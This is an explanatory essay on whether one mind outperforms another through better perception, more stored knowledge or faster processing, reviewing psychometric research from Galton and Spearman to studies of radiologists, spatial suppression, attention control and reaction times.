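# What makes one mind more capable than another: perception, stored knowledge or speed

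## The three accounts and the words they use

One mind can outperform another because it picks out more from the same evidence, because it already knows more, or because it works faster. Psychologists have argued over versions of these explanations since mental testing began, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers took up the argument when they had to decide what to build into their machines. The answer also matters for forecasts about superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. For instance, thinking faster helps with a long calculation but much less with an experiment that takes a year to run.

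Capability here means roughly an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is how Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Their definition doesn't specify how the agent achieves its goals, but several of the seventy or so definitions they collected do. F. N. Freeman began his with sensory capacity, V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed", and the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in an immense search space.

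### Two doctors, one scan

Suppose two doctors look at the same chest X-ray and only one finds the tumour. Her eyes may have resolved a faint shadow that his did not. Perhaps both saw the shadow, but only she recognised that it was abnormal. She may have remembered from a textbook that tumours are easy to miss behind the collarbone, and checked there. Or she may have been quick enough to examine the whole film in the time available, while he was not. The diagnosis is the same in all four cases, so it cannot show which one occurred. Radiologists differ markedly in accuracy, and *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* lists training, experience, search strategy and basic perceptual ability among the possible reasons.

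In *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022) compared 16 radiologists, who had each examined more than 10,000 X-rays, with 18 final-year medical students under different viewing conditions. Participants saw a chest X-ray for 200 milliseconds and judged whether it was abnormal. The students were guessing. The radiologists did far better than chance, but clearly worse when the film was upside down. An inverted film contains the same detail, and turning it over doesn't change what a radiologist knows, so neither sharp eyesight nor textbook knowledge easily explains the drop. With 500 milliseconds, the radiologists improved on upright films but not on inverted ones.

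In a second experiment, a red star marked a spot on the film in advance, so the participants no longer had to survey the film. They judged only whether the tissue at that spot was a nodule, a small round growth. This time the students also did better than chance, and orientation no longer made a difference. The radiologists' lead fell from about 1 to about 0.6 on the sensitivity index d′, which weighs correct detections against false alarms and is 0 for guessing. Much of their advantage seems to come from grasping how the parts of a whole film fit together. The comparison is imperfect because nodules may be easier to judge than the mixed lesions of the first experiment, and the groups were small.

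These exposures were very short. *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* (Sunday, Donnelly and Gauthier, 2017) set no time limit. Participants had to find which of four lungs contained a cancerous nodule, and saw the right answer after every attempt. Novices scored 53%, where guessing would yield 25%, while five radiologists and radiology residents scored 82%. Five is very few, and the professionals may have tried harder, but unlimited time was evidently not enough for the novices to match them.

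*Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reports that expert radiologists generally find an abnormality faster than novices, and that their eyes stop at fewer places on the way. A radiologist can therefore be faster because she takes fewer steps, even if each step takes just as long. In this dispute, speed means the number of mental or computational steps a mind completes per unit of time, which can't be measured by timing the whole task.

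### The rival claims

On the perception account, one mind is more capable than another mainly because it picks up more from the same evidence. On the knowledge account, the difference comes mainly from what the mind has already stored; a bold version of this account is that machine intelligence needs a vast store of facts. On the speed account, the more capable mind does the same sort of thing as the weaker one but takes more steps per second, so a slower mind would get to the same place given enough time. Each account is about what explains most of the difference, so its supporters can accept that the other factors matter too. The answer may differ between medicine, chess and mathematics.

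Testing the claim requires separating two senses of "perception". In the narrow sense, perception quality is how small a difference in a stimulus a mind can reliably detect, such as between two almost identical tones or shades of grey. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton's hypothesis that keener senses make for a better intellect uses this narrow sense. In the broad sense, perception quality is how much of the relevant structure in given evidence a mind recognises, in any medium, including text and mathematics. For example, a mathematician who notices that two problems have the same form is perceiving well in the broad sense, even though this doesn't require sight.

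Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, described high-level perception, which is close to the broad sense, as making sense of complex data "at an abstract, conceptual level". They also argued that nobody can separate perception from the rest of cognition, even in principle. If they are right, the broad account risks becoming empty, because one can redescribe any success as seeing what mattered. It remains meaningful only where an experimenter can vary recognition independently of other things, as Bilalić and colleagues tried to do with the red star.

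"Knowledge" is ambiguous too. Stored factual knowledge is the set of facts that a mind can recall and state, held in memory or, for an AI model, in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Learned recognition is the set of patterns, acquired by experience, that change what a mind notices, often without its being able to state them. The standard example is sorting day-old chicks by sex. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Yet the experts say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002). At least part of the skill can be put into words, though, since Biederman and Shiffrar found that detailed instructions about what to look for significantly improved novices' performance, according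 to *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* (The Last Word on Nothing).

Arguments about the three accounts most often go wrong over learned recognition. Experts may win because of what they have learned, but it doesn't follow that a large enough collection of facts would do as well. Nor does it follow that experts have better senses because they see what novices miss. Waite and colleagues note that teaching radiologists what to look for does not guarantee that they will find it, and that radiologists did no better than laypeople at finding the cartoon character Waldo in a crowd. Their skill comes from stored experience, which changes what they notice in one kind of picture. The perception account, in the broad sense, describes how this advantage operates, and the knowledge account describes where it came from.

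There may also be a smaller general component. In Sunday and colleagues' study, novices' scores on the X-ray test overlapped slightly with their scores on a test of recognising unfamiliar objects. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* (Smithson, Eichbaum and Gauthier, 2023) found that general skill at recognising objects predicted how well people classified blood cells as cancerous or healthy when they received feedback on all 60 trials. A first study, which gave feedback on only the first 10 trials, found no such link.

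### Correlation, general intelligence and its rivals

Much of the evidence about people consists of correlations. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across a group. Its square is the share of variance (the spread of scores around their average) that the two sets have in common, so r = 0.5 means 25% shared variance and r = 0.3 means 9%. A correlation does not show which variable causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

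Scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this pattern with a single statistical factor, called general intelligence or g. It typically captures 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Researchers still dispute what g is. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* mentions mental energy and mental speed among the proposals. Conway and colleagues think g may not be a single thing. In their theory, every test draws on several mental processes, different tests draw on overlapping sets, and no one process is necessary for all of them. The overlap produces the correlations, and g is a summary of them. Statistically, either a single underlying factor or overlapping processes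 can explain why the tests correlate. If Conway and colleagues are right, it is a mistake to ask whether g is speed or perception.

In 1943, Raymond Cattell proposed dividing intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the ability that rests on what a person has already learned. His former student John Horn illustrated the division with a puzzle. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? A pupil who has learned algebra can write an equation. A younger child might reason that half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, which averages one shoe per person, and answer 100. Fluid ability declines with age, while crystallized ability tends to grow (Pothos and Widdows, 2025, *Natural, Artificial,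 and Human Intelligences*).

Fluid and crystallized intelligence do not correspond directly to perception, stored knowledge and speed. Crystallized intelligence includes procedures such as algebra as well as facts. In a common test of fluid intelligence, people find the missing piece of a geometric pattern under a time limit, so they need to notice structure, and working quickly helps.

Random error in single tests hides relationships between abilities. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* reports that early studies comparing one short laboratory task with one intelligence test typically found about 10% shared variance. Random error limits the expected correlation between two tests to at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the degree to which a test gives consistent scores. In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability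 measures*, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave 24 tests to 255 young adults. One of their working-memory tests had a reliability of 0.68 and one of their reasoning tests 0.71, so even a perfect link between the underlying abilities would have produced an expected correlation of only about √(0.68 × 0.71) = 0.69. They observed a correlation of 0.20.

A latent correlation estimates the link between the abilities themselves. Researchers measure each ability with several tests and use only what those tests share, which removes measurement error and the peculiarities of any one test. The three working-memory tests and three reasoning tests correlated with each other at between 0.19 and 0.41. The latent correlation was 0.72, or about 52% shared variance, against 17% for the most strongly correlated pair of tests. Both results come from the same people and the same scores, so comparing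 figures from two studies makes little sense without checking whether each reports latent correlations or correlations between individual tests.

Working memory and attention control are candidate explanations outside the three accounts. Working memory is the limited amount of information that a person can keep active while doing something else. Attention control is the ability to hold on to a goal, resist distraction and let go of what no longer helps. In *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, Lee and Engle (2026) argue that attention control lies behind much of what working-memory tests predict, and that it explains a good part of the link between sensory discrimination and intelligence. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* takes the opposing view. Executive functions are closely related to attention control.

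Data from Robison and colleagues show why this is hard to settle. Fluid intelligence had a latent correlation of 0.75 with processing speed, and of 0.75 or 0.84 with attention control, depending on which attention tests were used. The set with the higher figure also correlated at 0.90 with speed. Those tests reward getting through as many items as possible in 90 seconds, so their design almost guarantees that a fast person will do well.

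### Three kinds of knowledge gap

A knowledge gap is something that a mind does not know, and gaps differ in what it takes to close them. Some facts, such as the melting point of a common metal, are already recorded and only need to be looked up. Proving a theorem that follows from axioms mathematicians already accept takes only reasoning. Existing evidence can only partly settle what side effects an untested drug has, and learning the rest requires someone to take the drug and someone to observe the effects over time.

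*Knowledge, reasoning, and superintelligence* draws a similar line for AI systems. A system can get knowledge from outside, as a language model does when it learns from text that people wrote, or produce its own by having new ideas or by acting and observing the results. The borders are not sharp. A pharmacologist can predict some of a drug's side effects from its resemblance to older drugs, and a better mind might predict more. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over how much more. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, object to the common, unstated assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded.

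### What would count as evidence

Each account predicts that a different kind of help should shrink the gap between two minds.

| Source of the advantage | Help that should shrink the gap | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, narrow sense | A larger or sharper image | The weaker mind detects the detail and still misses what it means |
| Perception, broad sense | A pointer to the part or pattern that matters | The gap is as large with the pointer as without it |
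| Stored factual knowledge | The missing facts, in a reference book for example | The weaker mind has the facts to hand and still fails |
| Speed | More time | The gap persists however long the weaker mind takes |

In practice, the kinds of help overlap. Pointing someone to the right part of an X-ray also saves them search time, so the shrinking gap in the red-star experiment also partly fits the speed account. Extra time lets a person look things up or practise. A single intervention therefore rarely shows which account is right, and the better experiments vary two or three things at once.

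A factor that hardly matters among people may matter a great deal when comparing a person with a machine, because a correlation reflects only what varies within the group studied. Working radiologists nearly all have adequate eyesight, so eyesight may explain little of why some read films better than others, but a radiologist who went blind could not read films at all. Similarly, human brains resemble one another in size, wiring and signalling speed far more than any of them resembles a computer, so correlations among people may understate how much these factors matter between people and machines.

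*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used IQ test, describes how the usual theory of g treats a statistic about differences between people as an ability inside each person. That step is already controversial for humans, and it is shakier for AI systems. In people, inferring broad capacities from an excellent IQ score has some support because abilities tend to go together across the population. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects that inference for AI systems, since a machine with a different design and history need not share the human pattern.

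Speed is the simplest of the three accounts. Pothos and Widdows observe that artificial systems exceed human capacity in essentially all processing characteristics, including speed and memory. But computers were faster than people at arithmetic for decades before any of them could hold a conversation, so speed cannot be the only difference between a machine and a person. This leaves open how much of the difference between two people speed explains.

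## Studies linking fine sensory discrimination to intelligence

If speed doesn't explain all of the difference in ability between two people, the more capable one may have finer senses. Tsukahara, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control*, trace this idea to Francis Galton, who wrote in 1883 that the better the senses are at picking up differences, "the larger is the field upon which our judgment and intellect can act". Galton meant perception in the narrow sense of telling stimuli apart, so if he was right, people who can distinguish two nearly identical weights or tones will also tend to reason well.

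Galton had the impression that men of marked ability were unusually good at judging small differences in weight, but he never investigated this systematically, according to Spearman (1904) in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Spearman surveyed the studies that followed and found mixed results. In 1893 J. Gilbert tested about 1,200 children in New Haven and found that those whose teachers considered them able were better at telling apart weights and shades. The same year, Dresslar gave 173 children objects of equal weight but unequal size. People nearly always feel that the larger of two such objects is lighter, and Dresslar found that the brighter children experienced this illusion more strongly. He concluded that intelligent children associate size with weight more firmly, so what they had learned about objects apparently made them worse at judging these weights.

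The best-known null result came in 1901 from Clark Wissler, a student of the psychologist James McKeen Cattell (no relation to Raymond Cattell) at Columbia University. Wissler compared students' grades with their scores on Cattell's tests of the senses and reaction time, and found correlations close to zero. The tests barely correlated with one another either. A null result was likely whether or not Galton was right, because Columbia students differed less in ability than the general population and the tests were too brief to measure anyone accurately.

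### Spearman's near-perfect correlation

Spearman thought earlier researchers had used faulty methods. He tested how well schoolchildren could distinguish sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. He concluded that "general discrimination" and "general intelligence" correlate almost perfectly, a result that depended on correcting for measurement error.

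His correction reverses the weakening effect of random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Suppose a pitch test and a reasoning test correlate at 0.40 and have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The corrected correlation is 0.40 / √0.30, or about 0.73.

This works if the reliabilities are right, but small samples give poor estimates of them. If a researcher estimated the same two reliabilities at 0.3 and 0.4, the corrected correlation would be about 1.15, which is impossible. The correction also assumes that errors on the two tests are unrelated. A child who has slept badly may do worse on both, which raises the observed correlation, and the division then magnifies the spurious part too.

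Spearman also corrected for error using the correlations between tests of different senses instead of ordinary reliabilities. This correction removes random error, but it also removes everything peculiar to hearing, sight or touch. Suppose that tests of pitch and brightness discrimination correlate at 0.25 because of a single shared factor. That factor then accounts for about 25% of the variance in each test. Even if the factor were identical to intelligence, intelligence would correlate with either test at only √0.25, or 0.5. A near-perfect correlation between intelligence and general discrimination therefore doesn't mean that someone with excellent pitch discrimination is likely to be highly intelligent.

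Galton thought that fine senses contribute to intelligence by giving the intellect more to work with. Spearman thought instead that discrimination and intelligence both depend on some deeper common cause, which he called a central function. On his view, improving a person's hearing would not improve her reasoning.

### What modern tests have found

Psychologists largely dropped the question after Spearman and took it up again around 1980. Tsukahara and colleagues report that later studies typically found correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 between intelligence and single discrimination tasks. Correlations of this size don't refute Spearman, because his claim was about what discrimination tests have in common.

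A century after Spearman's paper, Deary, Bell and colleagues (2004), in *Sensory discrimination and intelligence*, tested his claim directly in a similar sample of schoolchildren. They found a latent correlation of 0.92 between general discrimination and general intelligence, or about 85% shared variance. When they reanalysed data that Acton and Schroeder had published in 2001, the correlation was 0.68, or about 46% shared variance. Both correlations are high, but 0.92 would make discrimination and intelligence almost the same thing, while 0.68 leaves more than half of the variance separate. Like Spearman's method, latent correlations reflect only what the discrimination tests have in common, which can be a small part of each test.

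In *Visual orientation discrimination skills are tightly linked with specific aspects* (2023), Mikellidou, Lambrou and colleagues showed 92 young adults two striped patches in succession, each for half a second. One patch was always tilted at 45 degrees, the other at between 30 and 60 degrees, and participants said which was further clockwise. On average they needed a difference of almost 7 degrees to answer reliably. This threshold correlated with IQ at −0.39, meaning that people with higher IQs tended to notice smaller differences in tilt. The two measures shared about 15% of their variance. All the participants had some university education, which may have narrowed the range of IQs and so weakened the correlation.

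Many intelligence tests are visual too, so a person with good eyes, or a knack for looking at patterns, might do well on both kinds of test for that reason alone. Mikellidou and colleagues found that the tilt threshold also correlated with verbal IQ (−0.33), which counts against this explanation. However, *Visual processing deficits in patients with schizophrenia spectrum and bipolar disorders* (2023) reports that healthy participants' visual thresholds were related to a test of completing patterns (standardised coefficient −0.32) but hardly at all to vocabulary (−0.09). It remains unclear how far the link between visual discrimination and intelligence extends beyond visual puzzles.

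### The spatial suppression task

In 2013, a much stronger result from a single task revived interest in Galton's hypothesis. The task measures how quickly people can see which way an object is moving, and how much harder this gets when the object is large.

Each trial begins with a mark in the centre of a screen, to fix the participant's gaze. A patch of stripes then appears briefly, drifting left or right, and the participant says which way it moved. The patches range from about the width of a thumb at arm's length to four times as wide. After a correct answer, the computer shows the next patch of that size for less time, and after a wrong answer, for more time. This continues until the computer has estimated, for each size, the shortest exposure at which the participant is right on, say, 82% of trials.

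When the stripes have high contrast, people need to see a large patch for longer than a small one, even though a large patch might seem easier. Researchers call this spatial suppression and attribute it to neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the brain that respond less when there is also movement around the part of the scene they cover. Large moving patterns usually belong to the background, so a weaker response to them may help small moving objects stand out.

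The suppression index measures the strength of the effect. It is the base-10 logarithm of the threshold for the large patch minus the base-10 logarithm of the threshold for the small one. In the larger of the two original samples, people needed on average about 39 milliseconds for the small patch and 80 for the large one. A person with those thresholds would have an index of log(80) − log(39), or about 0.31, because she needed about twice as long for the large patch.

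Melnick, Harrison and colleagues (2013), in *A Strong Interactive Link between Sensory Discriminations and Intelligence*, found that the index correlated with IQ at 0.64 in one sample and 0.71 in another. People with higher IQs were quicker to see the small patch move, but relatively bad at seeing the large one move. This would change Galton's hypothesis considerably, because intelligence would go with discarding what usually doesn't matter, and a sharper sense of everything would be no advantage. At low contrast, where suppression disappears, the effect of size on a person's thresholds was unrelated to IQ, as this theory predicts.

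Melnick and colleagues' two samples contained only 12 and 53 people. They tried to show that small samples were enough by repeatedly drawing 15 people at random from the 53, and the correlation was statistically significant in 93% of these draws. However, this shows only that the correlation was consistent within their sample, because every group was drawn from the same 53 people, who may have been unrepresentative.

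Later studies with larger or different samples found much weaker correlations. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza (2018), in *Testing the link between visual suppression and intelligence*, tested 50 people and found a correlation of 0.43 after excluding three whose scores had an outsized influence on the result. The original sample included many people with very high IQs, and when the researchers removed everyone with an IQ above 120, its correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

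Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza also tested how well people could detect a faint striped patch surrounded by other stripes. The patch is harder to see when the surrounding stripes run in the same direction, which is another form of visual suppression. An earlier study of nine people had found that a similar effect correlated with visuospatial IQ at 0.87. The later study found a correlation of about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Suppression of contrast and suppression of motion didn't correlate with each other either, so the two tasks apparently don't measure a general ability to ignore irrelevant information.

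Troche, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *On the relationship between spatial suppression, speed of information processing*, found no link between suppression and intelligence in 177 young adults. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed a true correlation of 0.45. Their equipment leaves some doubt about the result, though, because they used an ordinary gaming monitor, on which suppression was weaker, and their participants needed about 82 milliseconds to see the small patch move, twice as long as in the original study.

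Makowski, Rammsayer and colleagues (2022), in *On the interplay of temporal resolution power and spatial suppression*, removed that doubt by using the same type of projector and software as Melnick and colleagues. Their participants' thresholds closely matched the original ones, and 99% of participants showed the suppression effect. But the correlation with intelligence was slightly negative, and it remained negative in the more intelligent half of the sample.

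| Study | People analysed | Display | Correlation of suppression index with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melnick and colleagues, small sample | 12 | CRT monitor | 0.64 |
| Melnick and colleagues, larger sample | 53 | Projector | 0.71 |
| Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza | 47 | CRT monitor | 0.43 |
| Troche and colleagues | 177 | LCD monitor | −0.01 |
| Makowski and colleagues | 273 | Projector | −0.17 |

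Weighted by sample size, the five correlations average about 0.03. Duje Tadin, who took part in the original study, is also an author of both of the large studies that failed to confirm it, so hostility to the idea probably doesn't explain their results. Arranz-Paraíso and Serrano-Pedraza found a positive correlation in people under 30, and so did Melnick and colleagues when they looked only at their youngest participants. These findings count against age as the explanation, though it might still matter, since the people in the two large studies were all 30 or younger and the original participants were in their thirties on average. Most likely, the small samples greatly exaggerated the link, if there is one.

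Both large studies did find that people with higher intelligence scores needed less time to see which way a patch was moving, whatever its size, but the correlations were more modest, at roughly 0.16 to 0.26. Makowski and colleagues also gave their participants four timing tasks, such as judging which of two intervals of around a twentieth of a second was longer. A latent factor behind these tasks accounted for 33% of the variance in general intelligence. After controlling for this factor, they found that the motion task explained no significant additional variance. Judging tiny differences in duration is perception in the narrow sense, so this result is closer to what Galton expected.

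### Attention control as the explanation

Even a reliable link between sensory discrimination and intelligence would not show that fine senses make people intelligent. The main rival explanation is attention control, which could improve performance on both kinds of test. In a tone-comparison test, a person has to be listening when the first tone sounds, remember it through a short silence, and compare it with the second. If her mind wanders at any point, she will do badly however good her hearing is. Over a hundred trials, her score may therefore depend partly on how well she concentrates.

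Tsukahara and colleagues tested this explanation in two studies. In the earlier one, 331 adults aged 18 to 35 compared lines, circles, and the pitch and loudness of tones. The difference got smaller after each correct answer and grew by three times as much after each mistake, so the difficulty settled where a person was right about 75% of the time. The participants also took three reasoning tests and three tests of attention control. In one attention test, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen, then a Q or an O appears for a tenth of a second on the opposite side. Anyone whose gaze follows the flash will probably miss the letter.

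At the latent level, fluid intelligence accounted for 62% of the variance in discrimination. When attention control was added to the model as a possible link between the two, their direct relationship was no longer statistically significant, a pattern called full mediation. However, the latent correlation between attention control and discrimination was about 0.90, and the data were compatible with a perfect correlation, which left little basis for saying that the two sets of tests measured different things. Two of the three attention tests contributed very little, so the attention control measure mostly reflected performance on the flashing-asterisk test.

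The later study used better attention tests and 392 people, nearly all of them college students. This time the discrimination tasks all involved hearing, while the attention tests were all visual. Fluid intelligence accounted for 36% of the variance in discrimination, and attention control again fully mediated the relationship. The latent correlation between attention and discrimination was 0.79, and processing speed did not explain it in a subgroup of 176 people. Working memory's positive relationship with discrimination became weakly negative once the model included attention control, which the researchers found hard to interpret.

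A mediation analysis can test whether correlations fit an arithmetic pattern, but it can't establish causation. If attention fully mediates the link between intelligence and discrimination, their correlation equals the correlation between intelligence and attention multiplied by the correlation between attention and discrimination. In the later study, intelligence and discrimination correlated at 0.60, and attention and discrimination at 0.79. Full mediation therefore implies that intelligence and attention correlated at about 0.76, since 0.76 × 0.79 is 0.60.

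Several causal stories predict exactly this pattern:

- Attention control improves both reasoning and discrimination.
- Intelligence improves attention control, which in turn improves discrimination.
- Fine discrimination improves attention control, which in turn improves reasoning.

The third explanation is a version of Galton's hypothesis. The product of the correlations is the same under all three, so a mediation analysis can't distinguish between them.

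It can rule out some other explanations, however. If attention tests were related to intelligence only because they require people to see or hear accurately, attention and intelligence should correlate at only about 0.47 (0.79 × 0.60), well below the observed 0.76. Tsukahara and colleagues tested this model and found that discrimination could not fully account for the relationship. Attention control therefore has some connection with reasoning that the discrimination tests don't capture, though this doesn't establish what causes what.

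The attention tests may partly measure perception, because telling a Q from an O in a tenth of a second is itself a demanding visual discrimination. Tsukahara and colleagues reply that sharp eyesight can't explain why people who do well at this task also do well at comparing tones. That is a good reply to an explanation based on one sense, but it doesn't exclude some general quality of perception that affects both sight and hearing. Researchers also disagree about whether attention control is a single ability. *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty* (2025) lists studies in which supposed tests of attention control did not consistently correlate with one another, or failed to form a common factor. If the tests don't measure a single ability, it is unclear what mediates the link between sensory discrimination and intelligence.

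The attention-control explanation has a plausible mechanism. Lee and Engle describe a theory in which sights compete for processing in the brain, and signals from frontal and parietal regions favour those that matter for the current goal. Someone who directs these signals well would perceive a line or a tone more clearly than someone with equally good eyes and ears who does not. Attention control would then partly determine perception quality in the narrow sense, and the two explanations would overlap.

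*Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (2026) describes the current view that sensory discrimination is related to IQ and that attention control may mediate the relationship. To test Galton's causal claim properly, researchers would have to change how finely people discriminate, for instance by training them to hear smaller differences in pitch, and see whether their reasoning improved on unrelated problems.

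### Recognising objects and faces

Tones and tilted stripes differ in only one respect at a time. Telling apart two similar birds or cars is harder to describe, because many features vary at once and a person has to find the ones that matter. This makes it closer to perception in the broad sense, though it involves only vision.

Researchers call the general ability to distinguish visually similar objects *o*. They usually measure it with invented objects that participants have never seen, because a birdwatcher would have an unfair advantage with birds. Any single test is a poor guide to *o*. Smithson and colleagues expect two tests that use different objects and tasks to correlate at only 0.3 to 0.4, but they report that the average of two such tests correlates at about 0.8 with the factor behind a set of six. The ability also seems very general. *Object recognition ability predicts episodic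 location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness* (Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) reports a perfect latent correlation between *o* measured with familiar objects, such as birds and planes, and *o* measured with novel ones.

The ability to remember novel objects by sight looks largely separate from general intelligence, unlike the discrimination of tones. *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* (2024) reports one estimate that IQ explains almost none of what different memory tests for novel objects have in common. The same tests help to predict how well people read musical notation and how well they learn to make medical decisions from images, even after researchers control for IQ. So one person can do a demanding visual job better than another because of a visual ability that an IQ test would miss, but this advantage doesn't carry over to reasoning in general.

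Measuring *o* also helps researchers separate a general talent for recognition from what someone has learned about one kind of object. *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability* (2026) gives the example of people with musical experience who took several tests of reading notation. Their scores on the different tests still correlated after researchers controlled for *o* and other general abilities. The remaining correlation probably reflects learned recognition specific to music.

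Face recognition was for some time the standard example of a perceptual skill unrelated to intelligence. Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine (2014), in *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*, put its average correlation with general intelligence across three studies at 0.01. In samples totalling more than 4,000 people, memory for words explained only about 3% of the variance in face recognition, and memory for other visual material about 7%. The skill also appears strongly heritable. Identical twins' scores on a face memory test correlated at 0.70, compared with 0.29 for fraternal twins.

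Newer evidence suggests that 0.01 is too low. Walker, Palermo and Gignac (2025), in *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication*, point out that many earlier studies used short intelligence tests or tested only university students, who differ less in intelligence than other people. They cite meta-analyses in which intelligence correlated at 0.26 with remembering faces and at 0.42 with telling apart faces that remain in view. In their sample of 253 adults from the general community, the latent relationship between face memory and general intelligence was 0.31. A broader factor, which also covered detecting faces, matching them and reading their expressions, was related to intelligence at 0.48.

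Face recognition is therefore related to intelligence but mostly separate from it. A correlation of 0.31 means about 10% shared variance, and even 0.48 means only about 23%. Two people who reason equally well can still differ greatly in how well they recognise someone they met last week.

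## Studies of mental speed and stored knowledge in people

People who react quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests, and the link is about as strong as the one between intelligence and a single test of sensory discrimination. *Binet's Error* describes the computer analogy behind the speed account, in which everyone runs the same program on an easy task but people with faster processors finish sooner. A faster processor would help with every kind of mental work, which would explain why people who score well on one test tend to score well on others.

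Psychologists often measure speed with a choice reaction time task. In one version, the Hick task, a participant faces up to eight light bulbs and presses the button beside whichever one lights up. Jungeblut, Hagemann and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of the Slope Parameters of Reaction Times and P3 Latencies*, give the formula that describes the results:

reaction time = a + b × log₂(number of lights)

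The constant a is the time taken by steps that don't depend on the number of lights, such as moving a finger. The slope b is the extra time for each doubling of the number of lights. Someone who needs 300 milliseconds with one light and 330 with two should need 360 with four and 390 with eight.

In the Sternberg memory scanning task, participants memorise a few digits, then see one more digit and decide whether it was in the set. Reaction time rises in a straight line with the size of the set. Sternberg took the slope of this line to be the time a person needs to compare the new digit with one remembered digit, so the slope comes close to measuring how long a single mental step takes.

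Jungeblut and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies in which reaction times correlated with intelligence at −0.24 on average, or about 6% shared variance. The relationship may be stronger in the general population. Deary (2003) complains in *Ten things I hated about intelligence research* that psychologists mostly test students. In a representative sample of 55-year-olds, reaction time with four choices correlated with intelligence at −0.49, or 24% shared variance.

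Deary reports that overall reaction times predict intelligence better than the slopes do in both tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if the duration of single mental steps were what mattered. Jungeblut and colleagues attribute this to measurement error, because a slope is in effect a difference between reaction times and so contains the random error of each. In a sample of 102 adults, they used a statistical model that removes this error and found that the memory scanning slope correlated with intelligence substantially more strongly than the raw slope had.

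### Inspection time: speed or perception?

A reaction time includes the time it takes to press a button, but an inspection time does not. In *How Do People Perform an Inspection Time Task?*, Eisma and de Winter (2020) showed engineering students two vertical lines joined at the top, one twice as long as the other, for between 14 and 153 milliseconds. Another pattern, called a mask, then covered the lines, and the students said which line had been longer. They had almost four seconds to answer, so responding quickly gave them no advantage. A person's inspection time is the shortest exposure at which they reach a set accuracy, such as 90%.

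The mask stops people from inspecting the image that lingers briefly in memory after the display has gone. This technique is called backward masking.

A meta-analysis of 92 studies found a correlation of −0.30 between inspection time and IQ, or −0.51 after correction for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* cites the same meta-analysis for a correlation of about 0.5 between backward masking and IQ and presents it as a finding about perception, whereas the psychologist Arthur Jensen treated inspection time as a measure of speed. The two figures of about 0.5 are therefore the same evidence, which some researchers have used to support the perception account and others the speed account.

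It is reasonable to see the task as a test of either speed or perception. The difference between the lines is obvious, and nearly everyone gets it right with a long enough look, so the task doesn't require unusually sharp eyes. People differ in how long they need, which suggests speed. But a person who picks up more from each instant of a display can also manage with a shorter display, even if she takes no more mental steps per second than anyone else.

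Concentration and understanding of the task also affect performance on inspection time tests. Eisma and de Winter found that students who blinked more while the lines were visible made more mistakes. A second group, which received clearer instructions and some practice, did much better. Accuracy correlated at only 0.18 with a short reasoning test, although a sample of master's students would tend to produce a low correlation. Ian Deary and Con Stough had warned that if intelligence affects how people approach the task, inspection time becomes "just another task that clever people perform well".

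Different measures of speed may not measure the same thing. *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence* found that inspection time and the speed of mentally rotating an image both correlated with reasoning scores but did not correlate significantly with each other (r = 0.21). Deary objects to citing "processing speed" as if the name explained such results. Researchers have used the term for reaction times, inspection times, pencil-and-paper tests and the speed of signals along nerves, and only some of these correlate substantially with one another.

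### Which stages are faster?

Schubert and Frischkorn (2020), in *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence*, review two ways of dividing a reaction time into stages. One is the diffusion model, which describes a choice between two answers. In the model, noisy evidence builds up towards one answer until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. Researchers fit the model to all of a person's reaction times and errors to estimate separately how quickly evidence builds up (the drift rate), how much evidence the person needs before answering, and how long everything else takes, such as taking in the stimulus and pressing the key.

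Only the drift rate is consistently related to intelligence, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 in several studies. More intelligent people's shorter reaction times therefore apparently don't come from faster finger movements or a greater willingness to guess. A high drift rate could mean either more steps per second or more evidence from each step, and reaction times and errors can't show which is happening. The inspection time task has the same ambiguity.

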